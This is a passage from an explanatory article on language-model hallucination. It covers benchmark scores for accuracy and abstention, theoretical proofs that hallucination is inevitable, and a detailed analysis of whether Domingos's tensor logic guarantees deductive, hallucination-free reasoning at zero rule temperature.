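The next table shows the most accurate model on each of three 2026 versions of the ranking. The accuracy and net score come from Artificial Analysis for GPT-5.5, from a later version for Claude Fable 5.1, and from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* for Claude Fable 5.2. The other columns are calculated by subtracting rounded figures, so they are approximate.

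| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

Between the two Claude models, the share of wrong answers halved, while the share of questions declined or partly answered stayed about the same. The improvement came from more correct answers, with little sign of a greater tendency to decline. It may be larger than it looks, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

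Which model ranks first depends on the score used. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on the earliest of these rankings, but it had only the third-highest net score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (33) and Claude Opus 4.7 (26). Gemini's accuracy was at most 56%, so at most about 23% of its answers could have been wrong, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not right. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined. A model that answered every question and got 99% of them right would have a hallucination rate of 100%. The figures above imply a rate of about 57% for Claude Fable 5.2, though only around 13% of the answers it gave were false. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, led on both accuracy and net score in June 2026 but ranked 15th on this measure,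 according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rates on version 1.1, both at 4%. Neither had one of the three highest net scores, all of which were 64 or more, so with so few errors, each got at most about two thirds of the questions right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. Another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the previous version, at 1%. A model can achieve a low rate by knowing little and declining nearly everything, so the rate needs to be read together with accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy in November 2026, but that ranking alone doesn't show how often GPT-6.2 Astra guesses.

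Laboratories have begun to report errors and abstentions separately. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes net score as the key measure in the report's factual tests, which the models took without web search. Even so, models haven't become steadily more cautious. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gives more right answers, which would raise its score on a benchmark that measured only accuracy, but it also gives more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

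The laboratories' own figures can also be hard to compare. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2%. About two hours later, OpenAI had changed that figure to 2% and the rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available models' performance. Readers can't compare these percentages with those of Artificial Analysis unless they know that both use the same questions and denominator.

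### Prompting and training for abstention

The simplest way to make a model abstain more often is to instruct it to. DeepSeek-V3 still guessed when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, but instructions work better in a narrow setting where the prompt supplies the evidence. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions, some of which they should have declined. When instructed to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined every question they should have, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

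GPT-3.5 Turbo still hallucinated on 6% of the questions, mainly where the evidence conflicted. A larger system built around the same instruction reduced this to 4%, but on a test of 50 questions that is a difference of one question. A second test used 100 questions with no evidence, so the right response was always to abstain. A program that printed "ABSTAIN" every time would have got full marks, so this test can show only whether a model obeys the instruction, not whether it can tell when to abstain.

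Comparisons between finished models show a similar trade-off. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests models with questions about entities in a database of facts and sorts the responses into those that match the entity's description, those that don't, and abstentions. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both matched the description on 38.8% of questions. Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma fewer than 3%, so Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%. Meta trained Llama 3 to decline, which may explain why it did so more often, although the two models differ in many other ways.

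Declining more often isn't always an improvement. On the same benchmark, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, and gpt-oss-20b declined 56%. *KGHaluBench* treats this as a fault and suggests that a model that declines should at least tell the user where to find the answer. The loss from declining depends on how many of those questions the models would have got right, which the abstention rates don't show.

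Reinforcement learning could reward well-judged abstention by including the confidence-threshold penalty in the score. But a model can also reduce its errors by declining every question. To be useful, it has to decline the questions it would get wrong more often than those it would get right, and the internal signals that distinguish them are imperfect.

### A proof that every model errs on some task

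Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no training or grading could remove hallucination completely. They treat a language model as a program that takes any string of text and always finishes with an output, and the truth as a computable function, f, that gives the one correct output for every input. The model learns from examples of inputs paired with correct outputs. It hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

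This definition leaves out the model's architecture, its training method and its sampling temperature. It therefore covers a model at temperature zero, along with any other deterministic program that learns from examples and always finishes.

The proof uses a diagonal argument, the method with which Georg Cantor showed that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Make a list of models, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and a list of all possible questions. In this small example, the answers are numbers:

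| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 2 | **7** | 3 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 5 | **9** |
| Truth | 5 | 8 | 10 |

The bottom row gives the correct answers, which are found by adding one to each number on the diagonal. Model 0 is therefore wrong on question 0, model 1 on question 1, and so on, however long the list is. A program can also compute these answers. For question 2, it runs model 2 on the question and adds one to the output.

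If the truth for each question is instead chosen to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. The argument requires a list that a program can generate. Xu and colleagues point out that such a list can include all current language models, because their running time grows only polynomially with the input. For any other computable model, a list of its own stages of training is enough, but the truth that makes it wrong may then differ from model to model.

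Xu and colleagues also name tasks that some models cannot do. Listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2^n steps, which is too many for a polynomial-time model once n is large. No program can decide in every case whether one statement of first-order logic (the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists") follows from another. Both limits still apply when a system is deterministic.

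The theorem does not explain everyday errors well, because it fixes the model first and then constructs a set of correct answers that contradicts it. It gives no reason to think that birthdays or chemical symbols form such a set, and it does not show how often a model will be wrong. A model could be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error in use, because the probabilities of all possible questions add up to one, and an infinite subset of them can have a very small total probability. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes this position in its title.

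### A program that never hallucinates

Kalai and colleagues reply that a model that never hallucinates would be easy to build. It would use a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, use a calculator for well-formed sums such as 3 + 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models that fit the distribution of text.

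Both results can be true because Kalai and colleagues start with the facts and write a program to fit them, while Xu and colleagues start with a program and look for any computable set of facts on which it fails. To make the calculator fail, they would need a set of facts in which 3 + 8 is not 11.

Xu and colleagues also treat abstention differently. In their formal definition, f(s) is the only correct output for input s, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever f gives an answer. In their discussion, they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but maintain that a model that answers any question outside its training examples will still be wrong under some possible truth. They add that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult a database or other tools, because these give it information about the truth beyond its training examples.

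Later versions of the proof treat abstention more strictly. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) considers a model asked for a grammatical sentence it cannot generate, and counts silence or refusal as failing the task. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that refusing such a query reveals incompleteness. That is true, but an incomplete system need not state anything false. If a hallucination is a falsehood presented as fact, the program with the database avoids hallucinating by leaving questions unanswered.

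The program's guarantee still depends on the database. If someone enters Sydney as the capital of Australia, the program will repeat the error every time. A correct entry can also go out of date, as one for Kazakhstan's capital would have in 2022. The calculator has to be correct too, and the program must match each question to the right entry.

A database of stored questions and answers can do almost nothing that people use language models for. It can't summarise a document or draft a letter, and it may not recognise a stored question that is worded differently. If it had answers to 60 of the 6,000 questions in the original AA-Omniscience, its net score would be 1, far below Claude Fable 5.2's 67 on the newer version. But the comparison depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty were nine points, the database would still score 1, while Claude Fable 5.2's published answers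 would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. A user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one might reasonably choose the database for the few questions it covers.

Most useful systems lie between the two. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025), both cited by Kalai and colleagues, show that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Knowing more can also make it harder to decide when to decline. In an example from OpenAI's summary, a small model that knows no Māori can decline any question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge its confidence in each answer.

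## How tensor logic would make a model reason deductively

The program with a database and a calculator never hallucinates, but it can only do arithmetic and look up what someone has entered. A logic program can also combine entries. Given that Alice is Bob's parent and Bob is Charlie's parent, it can work out that Alice is Charlie's grandparent, even if nobody entered that fact.

In *Tensor Logic*, Pedro Domingos (2025), a computer scientist at the University of Washington, proposes a programming language that reasons deductively using the same arithmetic as a neural network. He describes one way of using it as "immune to hallucinations at sufficiently low temperature". He repeats the claim and the formula behind it in *Tensor logic* (2026), a manuscript for the journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*. The temperature in that formula controls the logic and is separate from the sampling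 temperature.

### Facts, rules and what follows from them

Tensor logic builds on Datalog, a simple logic language with close ties to databases. A Datalog program consists of facts and if-then rules. Suppose it contains two facts about three people:

Parent(Alice, Bob)

Parent(Bob, Charlie)

A rule can then define grandparents:

Grandparent(x, z) ← Parent(x, y), Parent(y, z)

The arrow means "if" and the comma between the two conditions means "and". So x is a grandparent of z if x is a parent of some y who is a parent of z. Replacing x, y and z with Alice, Bob and Charlie gives Grandparent(Alice, Charlie).

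A rule can also use the relation it defines. Two rules are enough for ancestors at any distance:

Ancestor(x, z) ← Parent(x, z)

Ancestor(x, z) ← Ancestor(x, y), Parent(y, z)

In forward chaining, a program applies all its rules to the known facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. Here the first round derives that Alice is an ancestor of Bob, and Bob an ancestor of Charlie. The second derives that Alice is an ancestor of Charlie, and the third adds nothing, so the program stops. It now holds the deductive closure, which is everything that follows from the facts under the rules. Backward chaining starts from a question instead. To test whether Alice is an ancestor of Charlie, the program looks for a matching fact, then for a rule that could produce one, and then tests that rule's conditions in the same way.

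Both methods are sound, meaning that every conclusion follows from the facts and rules. Forward chaining in Datalog also always finishes, because the language has no function symbols. With a function such as "mother of", a program could go on forever naming the mother of Alice, the mother of the mother of Alice, and so on. Without functions, three people can form only nine pairs. Plain Datalog treats any statement it cannot derive as false, so it does not distinguish "no" from "I don't know".

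### A rule as arithmetic on tables

The Parent relation can also be written as a table, with a 1 wherever the person in the row is a parent of the person in the column:

| Parent | Alice | Bob | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Charlie | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If P[x, y] is the entry in row x and column y, the grandparent rule becomes

G[x, z] = H( Σ_y P[x, y] × P[y, z] )

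Each product is 1 only if both entries are 1, so multiplication acts as "and". Summing the products over every person y counts the people who link x to z. H is the step function, which turns any positive number into 1 and anything else into 0, so G[x, z] is 1 if there is at least one such person. For Alice and Charlie, the three products are 0 × 0, 1 × 1 and 0 × 0, which add up to 1. Every other pair gives 0.

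The step function H matters when there is more than one link. If a rule defines siblings as people who share a parent, the sum for full siblings is 2 because they share both parents, and H reduces it to 1.

The sum inside H is matrix multiplication. The general version, Einstein summation, works on tensors, which are tables with any number of indices. It multiplies matching entries and adds the products over the indices that do not appear in the result. Most of the computation in a neural network has the same form, with real numbers in place of 0s and 1s and some other function in place of H. Domingos's central observation is that a logical rule and a neural network layer are the same operation on different kinds of number.

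Earlier work had already connected the two. Cohen, Yang and Mazaitis (2020), in *TensorLog*, compiled logical queries into functions that run on neural-network software and that gradient descent can train. Domingos goes further by making one kind of statement, the tensor equation, the basis of a whole language. Domingos, in *Tensor Logic*, a set of slides with the same title as the paper, writes the rule that makes a parent's sister an aunt as

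Aunt[x, z] = step(Sister[x, y] Parent[y, z])

The summation sign is missing because the language automatically sums over any index that does not appear on the left.

Forward chaining means running such equations repeatedly until the tables stop changing. Shah and Zadrozny (2026), in *Implementing Tensor Logic*, did this with family records from the Bible, using 1,972 people and 1,727 links from parent to child. The full table has nearly 3.9 million entries, and about one in 2,250 is a 1. The first round of multiplication added 1,414 pairs of grandparent and grandchild. The table stopped changing after 74 rounds, when it held 33,945 pairs of ancestor and descendant. Shah and Zadrozny checked that another round would add nothing and that nobody had become their own ancestor. The number of rounds fits the data, since the Gospel of Luke lists about 76 generations from Adam to Jesus.

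The multiplication introduced no errors in those 74 rounds. If each round had been 99% reliable, the chance of an error-free run would have been about 48%.

### Facts as sums of vectors

With tables of 0s and 1s, tensor logic runs Datalog in a different notation. In this form it can't generalise, because a fact about gulls can't be applied to terns unless someone writes a rule connecting them. Neural networks generalise by using embeddings, in which similar things have similar lists of numbers. Domingos therefore proposes running the rules on embeddings, and introduces the method with random embeddings.

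Each object has a vector of D random numbers, scaled to length 1. The dot product of two vectors is found by multiplying them number by number and adding the results. A vector's dot product with itself is 1. For two different random vectors it is close to 0, with a typical size of 1/√D.

The program stores a set of objects by adding their vectors. Suppose the set contains Alice and Bob, with vectors a and b. To test whether Alice is in the set, the program takes the dot product of the sum with a. The result is a·a + b·a, which is 1 plus a small number. For Charlie, who has vector c and is not in the set, the result is a·c + b·c, the sum of two small numbers. The program answers "yes" if the result is above one half.

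As the set grows, the small numbers add up to noise. For a set of N objects, the noise has a standard deviation of about √(N/D). Both correct results, 0 and 1, are half a unit from the threshold, so the chance of an error depends on how large the noise is relative to one half. The table shows that chance for a set of 100 objects, assuming the noise follows a bell curve.

| Numbers per vector (D) | Standard deviation of noise | Chance of a wrong answer |
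|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.5 | 16% |
| 2,500 | 0.2 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | about 1 in 3.5 million |

Vectors at exact right angles would produce no noise, but a space with D dimensions has room for only D of them. Random vectors can represent many more objects than there are dimensions, but with a small chance of error. Domingos compares the method to a Bloom filter, a data structure that also saves space by allowing a small chance of error.

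The same idea works for relations. For the fact Parent(Alice, Bob), the program makes a table with D rows and D columns, in which the entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of Alice's vector times the j-th number of Bob's. It adds the tables for all the facts into one, called the embedded relation. To test a pair of names, it multiplies each entry by the matching numbers from the two names' vectors and adds up the results. Each stored fact contributes the product of two dot products, one for the first name and one for the second. When the program tests whether Alice is a parent of Bob, Parent(Alice, Bob) contributes 1 × 1, and the other fact, Parent(Bob, Charlie), contributes (b·a) × (c·b), which is tiny. The relation names can have vectors too, so a whole database can fit into a single tensor with three indices.

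To embed a rule, the program replaces each relation in it by its embedded version. For grandparents, this means multiplying the embedded Parent table by itself. The multiplication joins every stored fact to every other, and to itself, with a weight equal to the dot product of the two names in the middle:

| First fact | Second fact | Conclusion | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent(Alice, Bob) | Parent(Bob, Charlie) | Grandparent(Alice, Charlie) | b·b = 1 |
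| Parent(Alice, Bob) | Parent(Alice, Bob) | Grandparent(Alice, Bob) | b·a ≈ 0 |
| Parent(Bob, Charlie) | Parent(Alice, Bob) | Grandparent(Bob, Bob) | c·a ≈ 0 |
| Parent(Bob, Charlie) | Parent(Bob, Charlie) | Grandparent(Bob, Charlie) | c·b ≈ 0 |

The three false conclusions nearly vanish, but what remains of them goes into the next rule. To remove it, Domingos proposes converting the conclusions back into an ordinary table at intervals, rounding each entry to 0 or 1 at a threshold of one half, and embedding the table again. A program can do this after every rule if necessary.

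### How similar objects borrow conclusions

Domingos considers learned embeddings the most interesting case. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Pedro Domingos* (2025), a podcast interview, he explains that training moves two objects' vectors closer together if the program tends to draw the same conclusions about both. The Gram matrix, a table of the dot products between all pairs of objects' vectors, measures how similar the objects are. If the vectors are random, the table has 1s on the diagonal and numbers near 0 elsewhere, so every object is about equally unlike every other. After training, gulls and terns might have a similarity of 0.9.

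These similarities replace the near-zero weights in the grandparent example. A rule that needs a fact about terns can now use a fact about gulls, with a weight of 0.9. Domingos describes similar objects as "borrowing" inferences from each other, and calls the result analogical reasoning.

The rule temperature T controls how much they borrow. Domingos applies a sigmoid, a smooth version of the step function, to the result of each equation:

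σ(x, T) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x / T))

As T approaches 0, the sigmoid approaches a step function, which gives 1 for any positive x and 0 for any negative x. In Domingos's formula the step is at x = 0, so a program would have to subtract a threshold from the similarities first. Otherwise, any positive similarity would count as a full match. For only identical objects to count as matches at T = 0, the threshold has to be higher than the similarity between any two different objects.

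The next table uses a threshold of 0.95 to show the weight that a stored fact would get in an invented program about birds.

| Rule temperature | Same object (similarity 1) | Close match (0.9) | Loose match (0.6) | Unrelated (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the program contains the facts that gulls, albatrosses and puffins fly and that penguins do not. Each of the three flying birds has a similarity of 0.6 to penguins. At T = 0.5, the three loose matches give "penguins fly" a total of about 1.0, while the exact fact gives "penguins do not fly" only 0.52, so the program reaches a false conclusion even though the correct fact is in its database. At T = 0.1, the totals are 0.09 for "penguins fly" and 0.62 for "penguins do not fly", and at T = 0 they are 0 and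 1.

Setting the temperature to zero removes correct conclusions along with incorrect ones. Suppose the program has no fact about whether terns fly, but terns have a similarity of 0.9 to gulls. At T = 0.1, that similarity gives some support to "terns fly", which is correct. At T = 0, the conclusion gets no support because the program no longer draws conclusions from similarity.

Domingos says that at T = 0 the similarity table effectively becomes the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else, and the program's reasoning is "purely deductive". The program then draws the same conclusions as Datalog. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) agree that the two are equivalent at zero temperature, provided the embeddings are at right angles to each other and the list of objects is fixed in advance.

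### Why this temperature differs from a language model's

Domingos contrasts this with language models, which "may hallucinate even at T=0". A host of Machine Learning Street Talk objected that randomness and hallucination seemed to be separate problems, since GPT still hallucinates at temperature zero and a deterministic system can reason badly. Domingos replied that hallucination at temperature zero was exactly the problem with GPT, and that companies need a mode in which a system always obeys their business rules. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, lack such a mode.

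The host's distinction is right for sampling temperature. The contrast makes sense only because Domingos uses the letter T for a parameter in a different place:

| | Sampling temperature | Rule temperature |
|---|---|---|
| What it divides | The logits of the candidate tokens | The result of each equation |
| When it acts | After the network has computed the logits | At every step of inference |
| Effect of setting it to zero | The program takes the top-scoring token | The program draws only conclusions that follow from its facts and rules |
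| Can it change which answer ranks first? | No | Yes |

The penguin example shows the difference in the last row. Lowering the rule temperature moved the correct answer from second place to first, because it changed how much each fact counted before the program added them up. Sampling temperature acts after that addition, so it cannot change which answer ranks first.

Domingos writes a transformer as about a dozen tensor equations. Sampling temperature applies only in the last one, a softmax over the vocabulary that produces the token probabilities. The earlier equations include attention, in which each position in the text collects information from other positions in proportion to how well they match. Attention has its own softmax, with a fixed divisor that depends on the size of the vectors, so setting the sampling temperature to zero does not change this mixing. In Domingos's terms, a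 language model at temperature zero still reasons by similarity at every layer, and only its choice of word becomes strict.

Rewriting a language model in tensor logic would therefore not stop it hallucinating. Domingos told Machine Learning Street Talk that a transformer written in the new language keeps all its advantages and disadvantages. The claim of immunity to hallucination applies only to programs that embed objects, facts and rules in the way described above. Lowering the temperature inside attention would not turn a transformer into such a program. Each position would then take information from just one position, but no stated rule would govern what the network did with it.

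### A separate temperature for each rule

Different rules in one program can have different temperatures. Domingos suggests T = 0 for mathematical truths and a high T for rules that gather weak evidence. A bank might use T = 0 for the rule that a large transfer needs two signatures, and a higher T for a rule that guesses which service a customer wants based on what similar customers chose. The signature rule would then apply only when its conditions were met exactly. The programmer can set some temperatures by hand and leave the rest to be learned in training.

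The temperature can also change during a single problem. In the interview, Domingos compares this to simulated annealing, a search method that starts by exploring loosely and gradually becomes stricter. The program would start at a high temperature, using analogies to find promising directions, and cool to zero, where any remaining conclusion has a deductive proof. He argues that mathematicians work similarly, noticing resemblances between problems but still needing a proof at the end. Without the analogies, there would be too many possible proofs to search. He reports no experiment with this method.

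A user can also inspect the reasoning, because the program can convert an embedded relation back into a readable table at any point during inference. If the program wrongly named someone as a grandparent, the user could check whether the Parent table already contained the mistake. With a language model, researchers need tools such as sparse autoencoders to get even a partial view of the intermediate steps.

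### The comparison with retrieval

Many developers try to reduce hallucination with retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Domingos calls tensor logic "exponentially more powerful" than retrieval because it effectively retrieves both the facts and everything that can be deduced from them (their deductive closure).

In the Bible records, a retrieval system could search 1,727 links between parents and children, while forward chaining made 33,945 ancestor pairs available, about 20 times as many. "Exponentially" is too strong for this example, since the number of pairs can't exceed the square of the number of people. But the extra pairs answer questions that no single parent-child link can, such as whether Adam was an ancestor of Abraham.

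Retrieval and tensor logic also differ in which part of the system combines the facts. With retrieval, the language model combines them, and it can ignore or contradict the facts in its prompt, as Llama 2 did in Li and colleagues' experiment with lists of facts about films. Domingos also says in the interview that a transformer given true facts still hallucinates. In tensor logic at T = 0, fixed rules combine the facts, so the system should produce only conclusions that follow from them.

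### What Domingos promises

Domingos presents hallucination as one of the main reasons to adopt tensor logic. His slides list it among the "big pains" that the language could cure. In a conference keynote in April 2026, he was still describing tensor logic as a way to combine the learning ability of neural networks with the reliability of symbolic AI, according to Bochman's notes on the talk, *Tensor Logic* (2026).

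In the paper, he describes the reasoning as immune to hallucinations, but in the closing discussion he says only that tensor logic "potentially" cures them in language models. In the interview, he adds that this needs to be verified empirically.

Domingos also limits the guarantee to soundness, so it does not cover the premises. When a host asked whether deduction from a bad model of the world would be hallucination too, he answered, "If the premises were hallucinated, so will the conclusions be." Someone still has to write down the true facts, or a program has to learn them, and he accepts that nobody can be certain of having the perfect model. In language-model terms, he promises faithfulness to a set of facts and rules. A program that listed Sydney as Australia's capital, and had a rule that a country's parliament sits in its capital, would correctly deduce the false conclusion that Australia's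 parliament sits in Sydney.

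## Whether tensor logic's guarantee holds

Domingos claims that a tensor logic program at T = 0 draws only conclusions that follow from its facts and rules. This depends on the sigmoid turning the similarity matrix into the identity matrix, so that conclusions about one object don't carry over to another. The formula in the paper does not produce the identity matrix by itself.

### What the printed formula does at zero

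As T approaches 0, Domingos's sigmoid, σ(x, T) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x / T)), goes to 1 for any positive x and to 0 for any negative x. If x is 0, the exponential is 1, so the sigmoid is one half at every temperature.

The table below applies these limits to invented similarities, first with the printed formula and then with a threshold subtracted from x. The figures are calculated from the formula and are not in Domingos's paper.

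| Pair of objects | Similarity | Printed formula | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gull and itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gull and tern | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gull and penguin | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gull and teapot | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gull and hammer | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Gull and piano | −0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An identity matrix has a 1 where an object is compared with itself and a 0 everywhere else. With the formula as printed, the program would treat a penguin as a gull. Lowering the temperature makes this worse, raising the weight of the match between gull and penguin from 0.77 at T = 0.5 to nearly 1 at T = 0.1.

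Random embeddings have the same problem. The dot products between unrelated objects are close to zero, but about half are positive, and those pairs would become perfect matches however long the vectors were.

Even the plain tables of 0s and 1s give wrong results, because an unlinked pair has a sum of 0, which the sigmoid turns into one half. The step function that Domingos defines earlier in the paper turns it into 0. The two functions differ only when the sum is 0, but nearly every entry in a table of family links has that sum.

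The repair is to subtract a threshold θ and use σ(x − θ, T). Domingos already allows an equation to include an added constant, so this needs nothing new in the language. If every vector has length 1, the similarity table then becomes the identity matrix at T = 0 exactly when

largest similarity between two different objects < θ < 1

Domingos uses a threshold of one half for random embeddings, which is safe if the vectors have enough dimensions. He gives no threshold for learned embeddings, and one half is too low for the bird embeddings. A threshold of 0.95 works for them, but training moves two objects closer together when the program draws the same conclusions about both. Domingos describes nothing that would stop a pair from reaching a similarity of 0.96. If two objects ended up with the same vector, no threshold could separate them. A developer would have to check the largest similarity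 between different objects after every training run.

### When several weak matches add up

The guarantee also depends on whether the program applies the threshold before or after adding up contributions from different facts. Domingos applies the sigmoid to the total. In the earlier example, gulls, albatrosses and puffins fly, and each has a similarity of 0.6 to penguins, so together they contribute 1.8 to "penguins fly". That is above the threshold of 0.95, so the program draws the false conclusion at T = 0, even though no two different birds have a similarity that high. The earlier calculation avoided this only because it applied the sigmoid to each similarity before adding.

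A program can do the same by computing the similarity table in a separate equation, applying the threshold there, and using the resulting 0s and 1s in its rules. This removes false contributions before anything is added. However, the table needs an entry for every pair of objects, which is about 211 million entries for a database of 14,541 objects. Alternatively, the program can apply the threshold to the totals, as long as the sum of all false contributions stays below it. With random vectors, this requires longer vectors as the number of stored facts grows.

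Either way, the guarantee can be made to hold, and the error in the printed formula is easy to fix. But the fix defeats the purpose of using embeddings, because once the table is the identity matrix, an object's vector only identifies the object, as its name would in Datalog.

### Conditions for exact deduction

Rocha and colleagues assume the identity matrix, without testing the formula, and work out what must be true for a program to have one. The vectors must have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. Rotating the whole set of vectors doesn't change their dot products, so the vectors are equivalent to lists that each contain a single 1. The 1 is in a different position for each object, so its position is in effect the object's row number.

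The exactness therefore depends on training, which must bring the learned embeddings nearly to right angles with each other. Rocha and colleagues point out that learning can fail to do this, and they describe only the execution that follows as exact.

The list of objects also has to be closed, because a table has a fixed number of rows. If a family database has 1,972 people and a child is born, the child has no row, so the tensor can't apply the grandparent rule to the child even though the rule holds for anyone. Adding a row means enlarging every table indexed by people, and software that prepares its calculations for tables of a fixed size has to prepare them again. Rocha and colleagues suggest either keeping new symbols in a separate memory or writing out the rule and giving it to an ordinary logic engine.

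The rules must stay within Datalog, because a function such as "mother of" can create infinitely many terms, which a finite table can't hold. Each variable in a rule's conclusion must also appear in its conditions. Likes(x, y) ← Person(x) breaks this requirement because nothing limits y.

Tensor logic can express much more than the programs that meet these conditions. Domingos notes that it can express a recurrent neural network and is therefore Turing-complete, meaning that it can in principle express any computation. So a program written in tensor logic has the guarantee only if it also meets the conditions.

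### Where learned parts affect the answer

Most useful systems will contain something learned from data. To decide when this matters, Rocha and colleagues propose the rule that an answer inherits the limits of every fitted component on its inference path, and of no other components. They call a component fitted if training adjusted its numbers to match examples. An answer's inference path is the set of computations it depends on.

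If a neural network reads scanned birth registers and fills in the Parent table, and a rule at T = 0 then derives the grandparents, the network is on the path. If it misreads a name, the program will derive the wrong grandparent, however exact the rule is. A network that only suggests which registers to search first, while a person enters the names, is off the path, because a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot put a false name in the table.

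Domingos's idea of starting at a high temperature and cooling to zero can pass this test if the program checks the final proof using only stated facts and rules. The early analogies then only guide the search for a proof. But if the program has added a fact to the database by analogy, an error in that analogy can make the proof wrong.

Setting a separate temperature for each rule offers limited protection for the same reason. Rocha and colleagues describe these temperatures as a declaration of which parts of a program are exact. In the bank example, the rule that a large transfer needs two signatures runs at T = 0. But if another rule, at a higher temperature, decided who is an authorised signatory by comparing employees with similar ones, the bank would be applying an exact rule to a guess. To protect the transfer, the bank needs T = 0 for every rule that supplies the signature rule with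 facts, and those facts must come from a reliable record.

Errors from fitted steps can also grow. Suppose a chain has twenty fitted steps, and each can increase the incoming error by up to 50% and add up to 0.0001 of its own. The bound that Rocha and colleagues derive then allows a final error of about 0.66. This is a worst case, and a chain whose steps shrink errors would do far better. Because errors can grow this way, a component can look nearly perfect in a one-step test and still be unreliable in a long deduction.

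### What the experiments tested

Shah and Zadrozny describe their work as the first empirical validation of tensor logic. Of their three experiments, only the one on Bible genealogy uses pure logic. Its final table of ancestors kept every original parent-child link. The table lists 20 ancestors and 698 descendants for Abraham, and the ten generations before him match Genesis 11.

The genealogy program used tables of 0s and 1s with an ordinary step function. It therefore confirms that the matrix version of a Datalog rule gives the right results, as the algebra implies. The program had no embeddings, so it had no similarities for a temperature setting to remove.

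In the second experiment, Shah and Zadrozny trained embeddings on 245 capital-country pairs and 245 country-region pairs. Each of the 489 names had a vector of 64 numbers, and each of the two relations had a matrix for predicting the object's vector from the subject's. The training data never linked a capital directly to a continent. To find Tokyo's continent, the program multiplied Tokyo's vector by the "capital of" matrix and then by the "located in" matrix, and chose the name whose vector best matched the result.

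The model answered correctly for all seven capitals in the published results, including Canberra, which it placed in Oceania. Picking the right answer from 489 possible names seven times can't be luck, so the two learned relations do combine. But the published results cover only seven of the 245 capitals, and Shah and Zadrozny call this a controlled demonstration and leave the statistical test to their third experiment.

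The method also always gives an answer, because it ranks all 489 names and picks the first. It does this even for a question with no answer, such as which country Japan is the capital of. These matrices are the kind of linear formula that Lu and colleagues associated with invented answers in language models. A program would need a score threshold below which it answers "I don't know", and the experiment did not include one.

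The third experiment used FB15k-237, a public benchmark of facts about 14,541 entities connected by 237 relations. Shah and Zadrozny trained 256-number embeddings on 272,115 facts and built each relation's matrix by adding up its facts, as Domingos proposes. They then tested the program on 20,466 facts that were not in the training data. For each fact, they hid one of the two entities and had the program rank all the candidates, leaving out any other entities already known to be correct answers.

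The main score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all questions of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. If the right answer came first, second and tenth on three questions, the score would be (1 + 1/2 + 1/10)/3, or about 0.53.

A second version tested two-step reasoning. The researchers found 1,000 cases in which one entity led to another in two steps and a single fact also connected them directly. They removed the direct facts before training and had the program reach the answer by multiplying the matrices for the two steps.

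| Test | Mean reciprocal rank | Right answer ranked first | Right answer in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen single facts | 0.3068 | 22% | 48% |
| Two-step paths | 0.3346 | 24% | 52% |

The first result is respectable for this test set. Shah and Zadrozny, who were not trying to set a record, give about 0.29 for TransE, a well-known earlier method, and 0.478 for the best recent one.

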